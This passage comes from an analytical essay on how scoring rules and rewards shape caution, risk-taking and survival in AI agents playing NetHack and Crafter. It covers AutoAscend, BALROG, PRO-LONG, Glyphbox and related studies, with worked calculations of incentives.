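Staying near the surface reduced the danger from monsters but raised the risk of starvation. Piterbarg and colleagues point out that players have to keep searching new levels for safe food, and that monsters get harder to defeat further down. A weak hero who goes down to look for food therefore faces harder fights. New monsters appear on the first level and the hero can eat their corpses, but there are often too few to live on.

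Hambro and colleagues recorded how each finalist's games ended and how often heroes reached the Fainting stage of hunger. The three best hand-written entries and the three best neural entries compare as follows.

| Entry | Ended by quitting | Ended by starvation | Hero was Fainting at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | 34% | 5% | 95% |
| Second hand-written entry | 44% | 5% | 29% |
| Third hand-written entry | 16% | 7% | 76% |
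| RAPH | 46% | 4% | 31% |
| Second neural entry | 11% | 3% | 43% |
| Third neural entry | 5% or less | 6% | 48% |

Few deaths are listed as starvation, but hunger killed many more heroes indirectly. If a jackal kills a hero who has fainted from hunger, the jackal is recorded as the killer, though the hero might have beaten it easily while awake. A separate list of heroes' conditions at the end of the game shows that 32% of AutoAscend's games ended while the hero was unconscious from hunger. The figures for the second and third hand-written entries were 18% and 29%. If these percentages cover all games, including those that ended by quitting, about half of AutoAscend's deaths happened in this state.

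The 95% in the table follows from AutoAscend's third food rule, which is to pray for food only when the hero is Fainting. Nearly every long-lived hero will therefore reach that stage. Prayer must often have worked, since most of these games did not end in a faint. Still, praying at the Weak stage might have saved some heroes, even if it used up prayers faster.

Hambro and colleagues think that restricting heroes to the top levels probably contributed to these deaths. That explanation is sensible, but comparing the entries doesn't confirm it. RAPH and the third neural entry both seem to have stayed on the first level, and each lost slightly more heroes to starvation than the second neural entry did. Yet RAPH's heroes reached the Fainting stage less often than the second neural entry's. RAPH quit almost half of its games, perhaps before hunger became serious. Quitting removes many of the most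 successful heroes from the record, and nobody knows how they would have died. As in the 2020 experiments, the share of heroes lost to hunger also depends on how many die in combat first.

Jeurissen and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they gave AutoAscend's approach to NetPlay, an agent that runs on the language model GPT-4. In 20 games without advice, NetPlay's valkyries survived for an average of 1,292 turns and reached an average dungeon level of 2.6. The researchers then told NetPlay to stay on the first two dungeon levels until experience level 8, eat only fresh kills and watch out for some of its earlier mistakes. Its caution therefore came from its instructions, as AutoAscend's came from its code. In ten games with this advice, the valkyries survived about twice as long, for an average of 2,627 turns, and reached an average dungeon level of only 2.0. They also gained more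 experience, but many starved because they couldn't find enough corpses. Because the instructions were tested together, the food advice or the tips on mistakes may have helped the valkyries survive as much as staying on the upper levels did.

### Rewarding new ground

Hambro and colleagues concluded that future contests needed a measure closer to real progress, perhaps one that credits particular achievements. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts in 2026, addresses the same problem for agents that learn from reward. It argues that in-game score encourages camping because monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can go on killing easy ones near the surface without risking the descent. It adds that an agent playing perfectly for score would never win, since there is always more score to collect.

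That last argument assumes that a hero can live on the upper levels indefinitely. Heroes in the contest could not, because they ran short of food, so in practice the score available from camping has a limit. Rewarding score also doesn't always produce camping. The monk and valkyrie in the 2020 experiments were trained for score and still went down to about level 5, as did the skill-using agents of Cupiał and colleagues in their short runs. Camping works best for a program that fights well enough to survive on the upper levels and has plenty of time. An agent that will soon die anyway, or whose run will soon stop, has less to lose by going down, and each new level adds to its score.

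The 2026 proposal is to reward an agent for each map square it sees for the first time. Küttler and colleagues defined this scout task in 2020, and the proposal makes it the main measure of progress. Each level has a limited number of squares, so an agent that has mapped the first level can earn nothing more there. The whole dungeon is also finite, so the proposal includes a fixed bonus for winning, which would give an agent good reason to try to win once it had seen everything else. The proposal uses new squares rather than the progression score because that score changes too rarely to guide learning.

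The evidence that the new reward works is thin so far. The authors observed that an agent trained on it went significantly deeper and didn't stay on the early levels, but this was a qualitative impression. They measured an improvement in the number of squares seen, which they call modest. That improvement came from interface changes that let the agent read menus, see its inventory and choose items more easily, so it shows little about the effect of the reward. The 2020 results don't suggest a large effect on depth either, since agents on the scout and score tasks went about equally deep.

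After the change, a hero who dies loses only the squares it would otherwise have gone on to see, so the loss depends on where the hero is. On a fully mapped level, a hero who stays put will see no new squares, so any chance of surviving the stairs, even 1%, is better than staying for good. Under a reward for score, the same hero could still earn points from monsters that wander in, and a dangerous descent would put those points at risk.

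The new reward can still justify a long stay on the upper levels as preparation. Suppose that each deeper level holds 400 new squares, and that a hero has an 80% chance of surviving to map each one. With many levels ahead, the hero can expect to map about $400 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1{,}600$ more squares. If training on weak monsters first would raise the chance to 90%, the expected total becomes $400 \times 0.9/0.1 = 3{,}600$. The training earns no reward itself but adds 2,000 squares to the expected total, provided the hero survives it and doesn't run out of food. A death after training would also forfeit more than twice as many expected squares. A patient agent would do roughly what AutoAscend was programmed to do, which was to build up strength near the surface and then go down.

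An agent that discounts future rewards may never train its hero before descending. Suppose training takes 5,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, as it was for some of the 2020 agents. Even if the whole descent took no further time, its 3,600 squares would be worth only about 24 at the start of training. A hero who goes straight down can expect 320 squares from the next level alone, and these would keep most of their value after a few hundred steps of discounting. The discounted reward therefore favors going down at once with a weak hero. A reward for score has a different weakness, because the agent earns points for each kill during training and so has less reason to stop when the hero is ready.

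## Language models playing a single life of NetHack

Large language models can play NetHack without training on any reward, because the text they learned from already contains a great deal about the game. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests how well they play it, as part of a benchmark of six game environments. These range from grid puzzles that people solve in seconds to NetHack, which takes people years to master. In the original tests, the models played with no practice and no example games, so they could not have learned to play for BALROG's score. Any caution or recklessness therefore came from their earlier training, the instructions, or the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

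### What the model sees

BALROG first gives the model a list of actions with short descriptions and some tips. The stated goal is to get as far as possible in the game, with no mention of staying alive. The tips include looking for the stairs down and eating when hungry.

At each step, the model receives a written description of the surroundings, a map drawn in keyboard characters, and the hero's condition and belongings. Some tests add an image. The model replies with one action in words. If the action is invalid, the BALROG benchmark reports the error to the model and carries out a default action, such as waiting or moving north.

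The model also sees its last 16 observations and the actions it took. BALROG removes the hero's old health figures and lists of belongings from this history to save space. Sixteen steps is a short history for a game in which praying can be fatal even several hundred turns after the last prayer. The game also doesn't display a corpse's age, so a model that returns to one after 20 steps may have no record of when the monster died. According to *PRO-LONG*, the standard agent has no tools, so it can't keep notes in a file.

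Each model played NetHack five times in the 2024 BALROG tests, which is not many for a game with so much luck in it. *BALROG*, a summary of the method by the AI research institute Epoch AI, gives a range of 5 to 25 runs per task across the benchmark.

### How the progression score works

NetHack's in-game score is a poor measure of progress. Winning games can end with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, according to *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page on BALROG's website. Paglieri and colleagues therefore built a new score from a large collection of games played by people. For each game, they recorded the dungeon level and experience level the hero reached and whether the player won. They then calculated how likely a player was to win after reaching each dungeon level and, separately, each experience level.

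A run receives the higher of the two percentages:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(p_{\text{depth}}(D),\ p_{\text{experience}}(X)\big)$$

In this formula, $D$ is the deepest dungeon level the hero reached and $X$ is the highest experience level. The hero starts at level 1 on both, which is worth 0% by definition, and winning is worth 100%.

Suppose people play 1,000 games and win 15. Every winner has to get past the upper levels, so the value of reaching a depth is the number of wins divided by the number of games that got that far. If 300 games reach level 5, its value is 15/300, or 5%. If 75 games reach level 10, its value is 15/75, or 20%.

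Sixty of those 75 players go on to lose, some perhaps within a few turns, but under BALROG's rule they would all keep their 20%. $D$ and $X$ can't decrease, so a hero who dies on arriving at level 10 scores as much as one who arrives, climbs back to safety and is still alive when the run stops.

Death still matters to the score, because it ends any chance of raising it. A hero on level 5 might have a 30% chance of reaching level 10 by running for the stairs, or a 60% chance after some training. Counting only those two levels, the average score is 9.5% for running and 14% for training first. An agent that maximised the score would train if it had the time and could do so safely. Just before a step limit, though, it should take any staircase it could reach, even if the next level were certain to kill it. Such an agent therefore has an instrumental reason to be cautious, but only while it still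 has time to go deeper or gain experience.

### Whether the human odds carry over

The percentages come from human players, and people who get deep into the dungeon have often prepared for it. Suppose that 50 of the 75 players on level 10 had built up their heroes first, and 14 of them won. The other 25 had rushed down, and only one of them won. The prepared players had a 28% chance of winning and the others had a 4% chance. An agent that rushes down with a weak hero is like the second group, but it receives the 20% average of both groups. Its score is then five times its chance of winning, even if it plays the deeper levels as well as a person would.

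Taking the higher of the two percentages, for depth and for experience, makes this worse. A hero on dungeon level 10 with almost no experience gets full credit for depth and isn't penalized for the missing experience. A better estimate would be how often people won after reaching level 10 at that low experience level, though some combinations of depth and experience would be so rare among human players that the estimate would rest on a handful of games.

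The rule does give some credit for preparation, because a hero who stays on the early levels and gains experience can raise $X$. Cupiał and colleagues, who use the same score, point out that progress in NetHack is not strictly linear, since a hero may go back to earlier levels or enter a side branch such as the Gnomish Mines. Going back up to collect supplies may be excellent play, but it does not raise the score at the time. Descending into the Mines can raise the deepest level reached without bringing the hero closer to the Amulet.

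The score works reasonably well for ranking agents by how far they got. It is a much less reliable estimate of an agent's own chance of winning, and a high score doesn't mean that the agent looked after its hero.

### The results in 2024

The models made almost no progress. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 1.57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.58% from text alone and 1.16% when it also had images. GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. Seven of the 13 models scored zero in every text-only run.

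Few runs scored at all, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's average is 0.37%, and its standard error (a measure of the average's uncertainty) is also 0.37 points. With five runs, the two can be equal only if four runs scored zero, so GPT-4o's whole result comes from one run that scored about 1.85%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.48% when it played with images, again because of a single successful run, which scored about 2.4%. Paglieri and colleagues identify that run as the best of the 2024 tests. The hero reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

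A score of zero is hard to interpret because a hero can get it by dying in the first fight, by wandering around the first level until the run stops without gaining experience, or by walking out of the dungeon at the start. Paglieri and colleagues report that heroes often walked out at the start.

BALROG also includes puzzles that can become unwinnable while the hero is still healthy. They come from MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on NetHack, and require the hero to push four boulders onto four fountains. A boulder pushed into a corner may be stuck there permanently, making the puzzle impossible to finish. No model solved any of them. Carelessness about irreversible moves may not have been the cause, because the models also struggled with spatial reasoning and planning elsewhere, and often got themselves cornered in fights in narrow corridors.

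### Knowing a danger and walking into it

Paglieri and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing" gap. Models ate rotten food and climbed the staircase out of the dungeon, although they could explain in a separate conversation why both were bad ideas. Some died from overeating even though the instructions advised against it.

The researchers asked seven models five questions about NetHack, such as whether eating rotten food has any consequences and what happens when a player goes up the stairs on level 1. They graded the answers by hand, scoring separately whether the facts agreed with the NetHack wiki and whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the behaviour. They also graded whether the same model avoided the behaviour during its runs, unless the situation never came up.

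The table counts a model as knowing better if its conclusion was at least partly right.

| Mistake | Models that knew better | Models that made the mistake in play | Models that knew better and still made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 |
| Eating too much | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| Leaving by the first-level stairs | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible with a wand | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
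| Praying to an angry god | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 1 |

Rotten food is the clearest case of models acting against what they knew, since all seven knew to avoid it and five ate it anyway. Leaving by the staircase is a weaker example than the researchers' summary suggests. Six models left the dungeon that way, but only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had concluded that a player shouldn't. The other four had failed to draw that conclusion when asked directly, so their mistake looks more like ignorance. Both models that overate had reached the wrong conclusion about overeating. Across the table, models that knew better made nine of the 15 mistakes.

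Even in some of those nine cases, the model may have lacked a fact about its current situation rather than ignored what it knew about NetHack. The question about rotten food mentions the danger, but in the game the model has to notice that the corpse in front of it is old, and it may be unable to do so from 16 steps of history. A model may also go up the wrong staircase because it has misread the map.

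A stricter test would stop the game just before the mistake, ask the model what will happen if it carries on, and then let it choose again. If the model predicted the hero's death and still took the action, poor memory or a misread map would be an unlikely cause. If it chose a different action, it had failed to consider the danger when it first chose. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that better memory or reinforcement learning might help to close the gap. Memory should help most with mistakes such as eating old corpses.

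Later evidence comes more from incidents in play than from questionnaires. In *Agent Plasticity*, a character died praying after the model overrode its own safety check. The character was already close to death, so praying may still have been its best option. To call this a knowing-doing gap, one would have to show that the model had a safer option, such as drinking a potion or leaving by a nearby staircase.

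### NetPlay and Glyphbox

NetPlay, a GPT-4 agent that Jeurissen and colleagues published in March 2024, was an early attempt to give a language model more help by letting it choose from ready-made skills instead of planning every keypress. The researchers wanted a less predictable test than existing ones such as finding a diamond in Minecraft, which a player can do reliably by digging long tunnels.

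The advice modelled on AutoAscend roughly doubled how long NetPlay's heroes lived, though AutoAscend's own heroes lived far longer. The advice clearly changed how the model played, whereas the warning about overeating in BALROG's instructions did not always affect play. The longer-lived heroes also stayed on shallower dungeon levels, so they would have earned less credit for depth under BALROG's scoring. Their extra experience might or might not have made up the difference.

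In January 2026, a programmer named Kenny described a newer attempt, a harness called Glyphbox, on the personal blog *Vaguely Aligned*. Kenny had played NetHack on and off for years without winning. Glyphbox gives the model commands for finding paths and exploring automatically, and a way to save notes, so the model can spend less effort on walking around.

GPT-5.2 played 37 runs in Glyphbox and averaged 2.56%, with a best run of 12.56%. Claude Opus 4.5 played 48 and averaged 0.34%. GPT-5.2's average is close to the 2.4% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in its best run in 2024, so a typical GPT-5.2 game still did not get far. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about the same as GPT-4o did in 2024, even though it is a newer model and had a more helpful harness.

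The two models' figures aren't cleanly comparable because Kenny kept changing the harness, Glyphbox, during the runs. GPT-5.2's 37 games were therefore not all played by the same agent, and some of the difference between the models could come from the versions of Glyphbox they used. The explanations of why runs failed are Kenny's own interpretations, which no second person graded.

In that reading, the agents rushed down the dungeon before their heroes were ready. BALROG's score overvalues this behaviour, which may also explain how an agent can have a best run almost five times its average. A few heroes find the stairs quickly and survive long enough to reach a good depth, while most die early. But an agent that plays each level sensibly and is bad at fighting could produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart would require knowing the hero's health and experience at each descent, and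 whether it had a safer way to get stronger.

Kenny also found that the agents ignored food until their heroes were hungry. Walking past food that the hero will need later is a mistake, but waiting to eat it is not necessarily one, and AutoAscend also left its rations alone until its hero was Hungry. Leaving food behind may do little harm to an agent that rushes downstairs, because a hero who dies on turn 1,000 never needs it. An agent would therefore have to both collect supplies and descend more slowly to gain much from either change.

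One agent showed something closer to foresight when it saved a note to avoid a dangerous room. The danger would still be there later, and the note could affect the agent's choices after the room had dropped out of its recent history. Standard BALROG agents cannot save such notes. But this was a single note in a project of 85 runs, and it would help only if the agent read it and acted on it.

### Single-life scores in 2026

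A model can rise on the BALROG leaderboard without getting any better at surviving in NetHack, because the headline score is an average over all the games (Paglieri et al., BALROG leaderboard). In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a headline score of 32.64% but averaged only 0.58% on NetHack.

The best published NetHack run on the leaderboard is by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.61%. This is the highest of five runs, so the model's average is lower unless all five scored the same. Scores cannot be negative, so the average must be at least a fifth of the best score, or about 4.1%. Even this minimum is higher than GPT-5.2's 2.56% in Glyphbox and more than twice o1-preview's 1.57% in 2024.

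Best scores are harder to compare because more attempts give a model more chances of a lucky run. GPT-5.2's best score, 12.56%, came from 37 attempts. Five of those runs picked at random would include that one only about 14% of the time, so its best score from five attempts would usually be lower. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in far fewer attempts, although it used a different harness.

The definition of the score also allows a rough comparison with people. If about 1.5% of human games end in a win, as on public servers in 2024, then at least 7% of games must get far enough to score 20.61%, since 1.5% is about 20.6% of 7.3%. That is about one game in 14, and five human games picked at random would include at least one that good nearly a third of the time. These figures are approximate because BALROG's collection of games may have a different win rate. Judging by these figures, GPT-6 Astra's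 best run would be a good but not exceptional game for an ordinary player on a public server, where many players are beginners.

A score of 20.61% could come either from a careful hero gaining experience or from a weak one rushing down the dungeon and dying on arrival. Reporting the highest dungeon level and the highest experience level together would help distinguish the two, and reporting the number of turns spent on each dungeon level would help more.

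*PRO-LONG* reports a best single run of 25.7% for an agent that can write and run code, about five points above GPT-6 Astra's best run. The agent keeps a complete log of the game and can search it, which removes the 16-step limit on memory. It can check when it last prayed or, before eating a corpse, when it killed the monster. Both scores are the highest of several attempts, so they don't show how much the log helps in one life.

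The coding agents may send up to 30 actions at a time before seeing the result. This saves time on an empty level, but a wounded hero can walk into a monster before the model can react. The number of actions an agent sends when its hero is in danger would be a useful sign of caution, but BALROG's score does not record it.

Each of these runs lasts at most 20,000 actions. Even an excellent player would usually run out of actions before winning, so an agent has little reason to save rare items for the last part of the dungeon.

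## Five lives in the same dungeon

People usually learn NetHack by dying in it many times, and *PRO-LONG* tests whether language models can do the same. An agent plays five games in a row, which the researchers call a lifetime, and can look up what happened in earlier games. Death still ends each game permanently, and the next hero starts on turn one with nothing. But all five games use the same seed, the number that fixes a randomly generated world, so the agent returns to a dungeon it has partly seen.

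### What the agents could remember

After every action, the software adds the action, the agent's plan and the resulting screen to a text file. It never shortens or summarises these entries, and it keeps them when the hero dies. The file soon becomes too long to read in full, so the agent writes short programs to search it.

The comparison agent uses the same model and coding tools and also plays five lives on one seed, but it has no log. It sees the current screen and any earlier screens that still fit in the model's working memory, and it can write notes to itself. The researchers do not specify whether those notes survive the hero's death. The experiment compares a complete record with the agent's own notes if they do, and a memory of earlier lives with very little memory if they don't.

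The researchers tell both agents that death in NetHack is permanent and that they should avoid trading attacks at low health when they could escape or recover. The instructions give the goal as "to maximize your chance of eventually ascending" and recommend surviving, gaining experience and going down only when prepared. BALROG's original instructions did not mention staying alive. An agent that retreats when wounded may just be following instructions, though the advice alone can't explain a difference between two agents that both received it.

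The software also partly protects the hero when an agent sends a batch of actions. It stops the batch if the hero takes damage, reaches a new level or meets a new monster, but the hero can still walk towards a monster that was already in view.

An agent with the log took a little over 24,000 actions across its five lives, or about 5,000 per life, so few lives can have reached the limit of 20,000. No agent won, so nearly all the other lives must have ended with the hero dying or leaving the dungeon. At most, the log helped heroes get further before they died.

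### How much the log helped

For each lifetime, the researchers took the best of the five progression scores, then averaged these best scores. GPT-5.6 played using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a simpler harness.

| Model | Lifetimes with the log | Lifetimes without it | Average best score with the log | Average best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
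| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log gave only a modest advantage in the first life, when it contained nothing from earlier lives, so most of the final gap probably comes from what agents carried over between lives rather than from better memory within each life.

Results varied widely. The best first life, by GPT-5.6 with the log, scored 25.66%, and the best life overall scored 40.8%. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two lives below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while scores in lifetimes without it mostly stayed low. The researchers plot the averages with standard errors, along with every lifetime's scores.

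The averages do not depend on one lucky lifetime. GPT-5.6 with the log would still average about 22.7% if its best lifetime were excluded. Kimi's best lifetime with the log reached 37.9%, and the other 14 averaged about 9.4%, well above its 5.1% average without the log.

Kimi's record is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Its highest score across all lifetimes rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth lives. But even if Kimi had played equally well in all 75 of its lives with the log, there would have been a 40% chance that its best score came from one of the 30 fourth and fifth lives.

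These scores are also hard to compare with human play. The people whose games were used to set the progression score normally explored a new dungeon every time. An agent in its fifth life may get deep partly because it has explored the same dungeon before, so its chance of winning from that point could be much lower than the score suggests.

### Why the best of five favours gambling

Taking the best score from several lives changes which style of play looks good. Suppose one policy always scores 10, while another scores 40 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The steady policy has the higher average, 10 against 8. Over five independent lives, its best score is still 10. The gambling policy fails in all five lives with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so its expected best score is

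$$40 \times (1 - 0.8^5) \approx 26.9 .$$

With two lives, the gambler already has the higher expected best score, at 14.4. Once the best score is 10, another steady life adds nothing to it, while a gamble adds an average of 6 points.

The agents' instructions did not include this scoring rule. The goal of "eventually ascending" could still encourage gambling, because one win in five lives would fully achieve it. A player with five attempts also has less reason to fear any one death than a player with only one.

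The comparison agent also had five lives, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the log's advantage, but a change in style could. In the example, switching from the steady policy to the gambling one multiplies the best-of-five score by 2.7 and lowers the average. The log roughly doubled the best scores, so the whole gain could in principle come from more variable play. The plots of individual lifetimes show the score of every life, which allows a simple check. If agents learned to play better, their fifth lives should score higher on average than their first lives. The best score is unsuitable for this check because it never falls as lives are added, even if the agents learn nothing.

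Another way to remove the advantage of gambling is to count every life. In *EvoTest*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents play the same text adventure several times from an identical start. They divided the total score from all attempts by the most the agent could have earned. Under that rule, a steady policy scores higher than a gambling one.

EvoTest, their own system, uses a second language model to rewrite the player's instructions, memory and settings after each game. It also tracks each version's average score and can return to an older version. When He and colleagues removed this safeguard, the system sometimes adopted a risky change after one lucky high score, and its later results fell sharply. On the game *Detective*, its share of the possible points dropped from 0.94 to 0.68. An agent that judges its strategies by their best result can therefore make the same mistake as a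 researcher who reports only the best life.

### Remembering the dungeon

If the log did improve play, agents may have learned to be more careful, got better at fighting and using items, or simply remembered the dungeon. Remembering the dungeon is normally useless because every run has new levels, but a fixed seed can repeat them, and the researchers suggest in their prompt that agents use the log to track explored routes and stairs.

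It is less clear how much of the dungeon repeats. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009), a post from a project to write a NetHack-playing program, explains that two games with the same seed and character begin with the same map and statistics. They stay identical only while both players make the same moves. A different action can use up more or fewer random numbers, and the games diverge from then on.

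NetHack creates each deeper level when the hero first arrives there, so the layout of level 2 may depend on what the hero did on level 1, unless the experimenters fixed level creation separately. Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup's *What is seeding?* describes the same problem in that game, which is similar to NetHack. Its developers had to rework existing code so that one seed would give every player an identical dungeon. *PRO-LONG* does not specify whether the deeper levels matched from life to life.

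If they did match, knowing the way could greatly improve survival. Suppose a hero has a 0.05% chance of dying each turn and needs 1,000 turns to find the stairs on each of four levels. The hero survives all four about 14% of the time. If the hero can use the log to find the stairs in only 200 turns per level, it survives about 67% of the time. It survives more often only because it spends fewer turns in danger, not because it is more careful or better at fighting.

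Even if only the first level repeats, some knowledge stays useful. At the start of each game, NetHack randomly assigns each type of potion an appearance, such as purple-red. If an agent drinks a purple-red potion in its first life and finds that it heals, it can save purple-red potions for emergencies in the next four. Testing unknown potions might then be good play in the first life but needlessly dangerous in the fifth. An observer who saw the agent stop testing them could easily think that its deaths had taught it caution.

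### Telling care from tactics

One scene from the experiment shows how hard it can be to classify a single decision. A hero with 11 of its 40 hit points left stands next to a troll. The agent zaps the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into a random other kind. This could be prudent, because the instructions advise against trading blows with an enemy that is likely to win. It is also a gamble, because the new monster might be worse and the zap uses one of the wand's limited charges. Judging the choice would require knowing whether the hero could have escaped and what else it was carrying.

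Over many lives, the explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What later lives should show |
|---|---|
| Memory of the dungeon | Fewer turns spent finding the stairs, with about the same danger per turn on each level |
| More careful play | Earlier retreats, and fewer fights begun at low health |
| Better tactics | More wins against the same kinds of monster, from the same health and experience |

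The published plots show only progression scores, which are not enough to distinguish these patterns. The logs also record the map and the hero's condition after every action. The researchers have released code and logs. If these include the NetHack games, anyone could compare the maps from different lives to see whether the deeper levels repeated, and count how often heroes entered fights at low health and how those fights ended.

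It would help to compare the counts for heroes on the same dungeon level. A hero who reaches level 8 meets more dangerous monsters than one who dies on level 2, so an agent's danger per turn could rise even as its play improved. Caution also overlaps with tactics, because an agent that has learned which monsters it can beat will avoid the others.

A sixth life in a dungeon with a new seed would give a cleaner test. The agent could keep its log from the first five lives and be compared with an agent whose log is empty. Old maps and potion identities would no longer help, but any lasting improvement in caution or tactics should still raise the average score. Keeping the old seed but erasing the log after each death would instead test how much of the gain comes from searching the record of the current life.

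### Other agents that learn between attempts

Some recent work does change the world between attempts. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes DemoEvolve, a system that uses games played by people to improve the harness around a language model. It was tested on Slay the Spire 2, in which a character fights up a tower with a deck of cards and a lost fight ends the run. On seeds set aside for testing, the average floor reached rose from 18.17 to 28.83. Neither a remembered map nor best-of-k scoring can explain that gain, because the seeds were new and the figure is an average. However, the system learned partly from human play, and a higher floor could come from stronger decks and better fighting as easily as from caution.

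*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called TheoryCoder-2 on several MiniHack levels. The agent learned a general rule for moving to a chosen place in one small room, then reused it in a larger room, a room with traps and a room with a monster, without any new output from the language model. A version that started each level with no earlier knowledge solved the same levels, so reusing the rule saved computation but didn't prevent any failures.

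Improvement from remembering earlier attempts is less impressive when the world stays the same. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents trained by reinforcement learning were shown their earlier attempts and their own reflections on them. The share of Minesweeper games they solved within three tries rose from 55.1% to 60.4%. Uncovering a mine ends the game, so if the three tries used the same board, remembering where the mine was could explain the improvement. On an online shopping task, the same kind of memory slightly lowered the success rate, from 75.2% to 74.0%.

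A full record can also fail to help. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on puzzles that can become unwinnable, for example when the player has used up the free holes. It let agents that had reached such a dead end start again with different kinds of memory. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Agents with the complete history repeated their dead end at least as often as agents without it.

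The agents' summaries suggest a reason. All 24 blamed the failure on clumsy execution or missing information, such as a click that had not registered, and none recognised that the free holes had run out. Fifteen advised continuing the failed plan in the next attempt. A NetHack agent reviewing its log could similarly blame the monster that killed the hero and overlook a potion it wasted thousands of entries earlier.

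## Crafter, where death costs less than one achievement

Unlike most of the NetHack rewards, Crafter's reward includes health, so we can calculate exactly how much reward an agent loses by dying.

Each run of Crafter takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees an area of nine by seven squares around its character, with a panel below that shows the character's condition and belongings. The agent can take 17 actions, such as moving, sleeping, placing a stone or making a pickaxe.

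Hafner defined 22 achievements for the game. Collecting wood is one of the easiest. Collecting a diamond is much harder because it requires an iron pickaxe, which the character can make only from wood, coal and iron while beside a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

The character starts with nine points each of health, food, water and energy, as the opening observation printed by Paglieri and colleagues shows. Nine is the maximum for health. Food, water and energy fall over time, and once any of them reaches zero, the character starts losing health. Zombies on the grass and skeletons in the caves also reduce health. There are more zombies at night, when the agent also sees less. Health recovers gradually if the character is not hungry, thirsty or tired.

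An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Falling into lava kills the character immediately. Death is permanent, but lasting resource loss matters less than in NetHack, because the character can gather most supplies again and the game keeps adding new cows. A growing plant is an exception because it takes many hundreds of steps to ripen, so a character that loses one to monsters also loses the time spent waiting.

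### The price of a death

An agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in a run. It also loses 0.1 for every health point its character loses and gains 0.1 for every point regained. Hafner adds no separate penalty for dying, reasoning that the health penalty already covers it.

As with the healers in the NetHack Challenge, the gains and losses cancel out over a run. If a character unlocks $n$ achievements and ends with $h$ health points, the total reward is

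$$n - \frac{9-h}{10} .$$

A character that dies has health $h = 0$ and earns $n - 0.9$ for $n$ achievements, regardless of how much health it lost and recovered earlier. Dying after ten achievements therefore earns 9.1, while surviving in full health with nine earns 9.0. An agent that maximises its total reward should sacrifice its character for one more achievement if there is nothing else left to collect.

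Usually the character still has achievements left to unlock. If it could expect to unlock $V$ more by staying alive, and to finish in full health, then dying reduces its expected reward by $0.9 + V$. Suppose it can unlock one extra achievement now, but will then die with probability $p$. The achievement is worth the risk if $p$ is below $1/(0.9+V)$.

| Further achievements expected | Cost of dying | Highest risk worth taking for one achievement |
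|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.9 | 8% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.9 | Certain death |

If the danger comes before the achievement, as when a character must pass lava to reach a diamond, the limit drops to $1/(1.9+V)$. Even then, the last achievement is worth up to a 53% chance of dying.

The same agent can therefore look careful at the start of a run and reckless later, even though its values haven't changed. $V$ falls each time the agent unlocks an achievement and as the step limit approaches. It also depends on skill, because an agent that can't make iron tools has fewer achievements within reach and so has less to lose by dying than a better player in the same position.

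Discounting makes future achievements count for less relative to an immediate loss of health. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) tried several discount factors and settled on 0.95. At that value, an achievement 45 or more steps away counts for less than a health point lost now, compared with about 230 steps at 0.99. A newly planted sapling is worth almost nothing as a source of future reward to an agent trained at 0.95. The immediate loss of up to 0.9 may be most of that agent's reason to avoid death, even though the achievements still to come would count for far more without discounting.

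### What the Crafter score counts

Researchers usually compare agents by the Crafter score rather than by reward. Hafner defines it as

$$S = \sqrt[22]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})} - 1 ,$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. This is a geometric mean of the success rates, adjusted so that a single zero does not reduce the whole score to zero. It gives extra weight to rare successes at difficult achievements.

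A game with only two achievements shows the effect. If an agent unlocks the easy one in every run and never unlocks the hard one, its score is $\sqrt{101 \times 1} - 1$, or about 9.0. If another agent unlocks the easy one in 90% of runs and the hard one in 1%, its score is $\sqrt{91 \times 2} - 1$, or about 12.5. The second agent scores higher even though it averages 0.91 achievements per run and the first averages 1.00. Its score would be the same if those rates came from trying a dangerous shortcut that killed its character early in a tenth of its runs.

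An achievement counts in full even if the character dies on the next step, so survival helps the score only by giving the agent more time to unlock others.

Living longer can even lower an agent's success rate in Hafner's standard test, which counts every episode in the first million training steps equally. Suppose an agent spends the first half of training in lives of 200 steps, or 2,500 episodes, without unlocking a certain achievement. It then learns to live for 5,000 steps and unlocks the achievement every time. The second half contains only 100 episodes, so the success rate is 100 out of 2,600, or about 4%. If the agent had instead kept dying after 200 steps but unlocked the achievement in half of its later lives, the rate would be 25%.

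### Shelters and plantations

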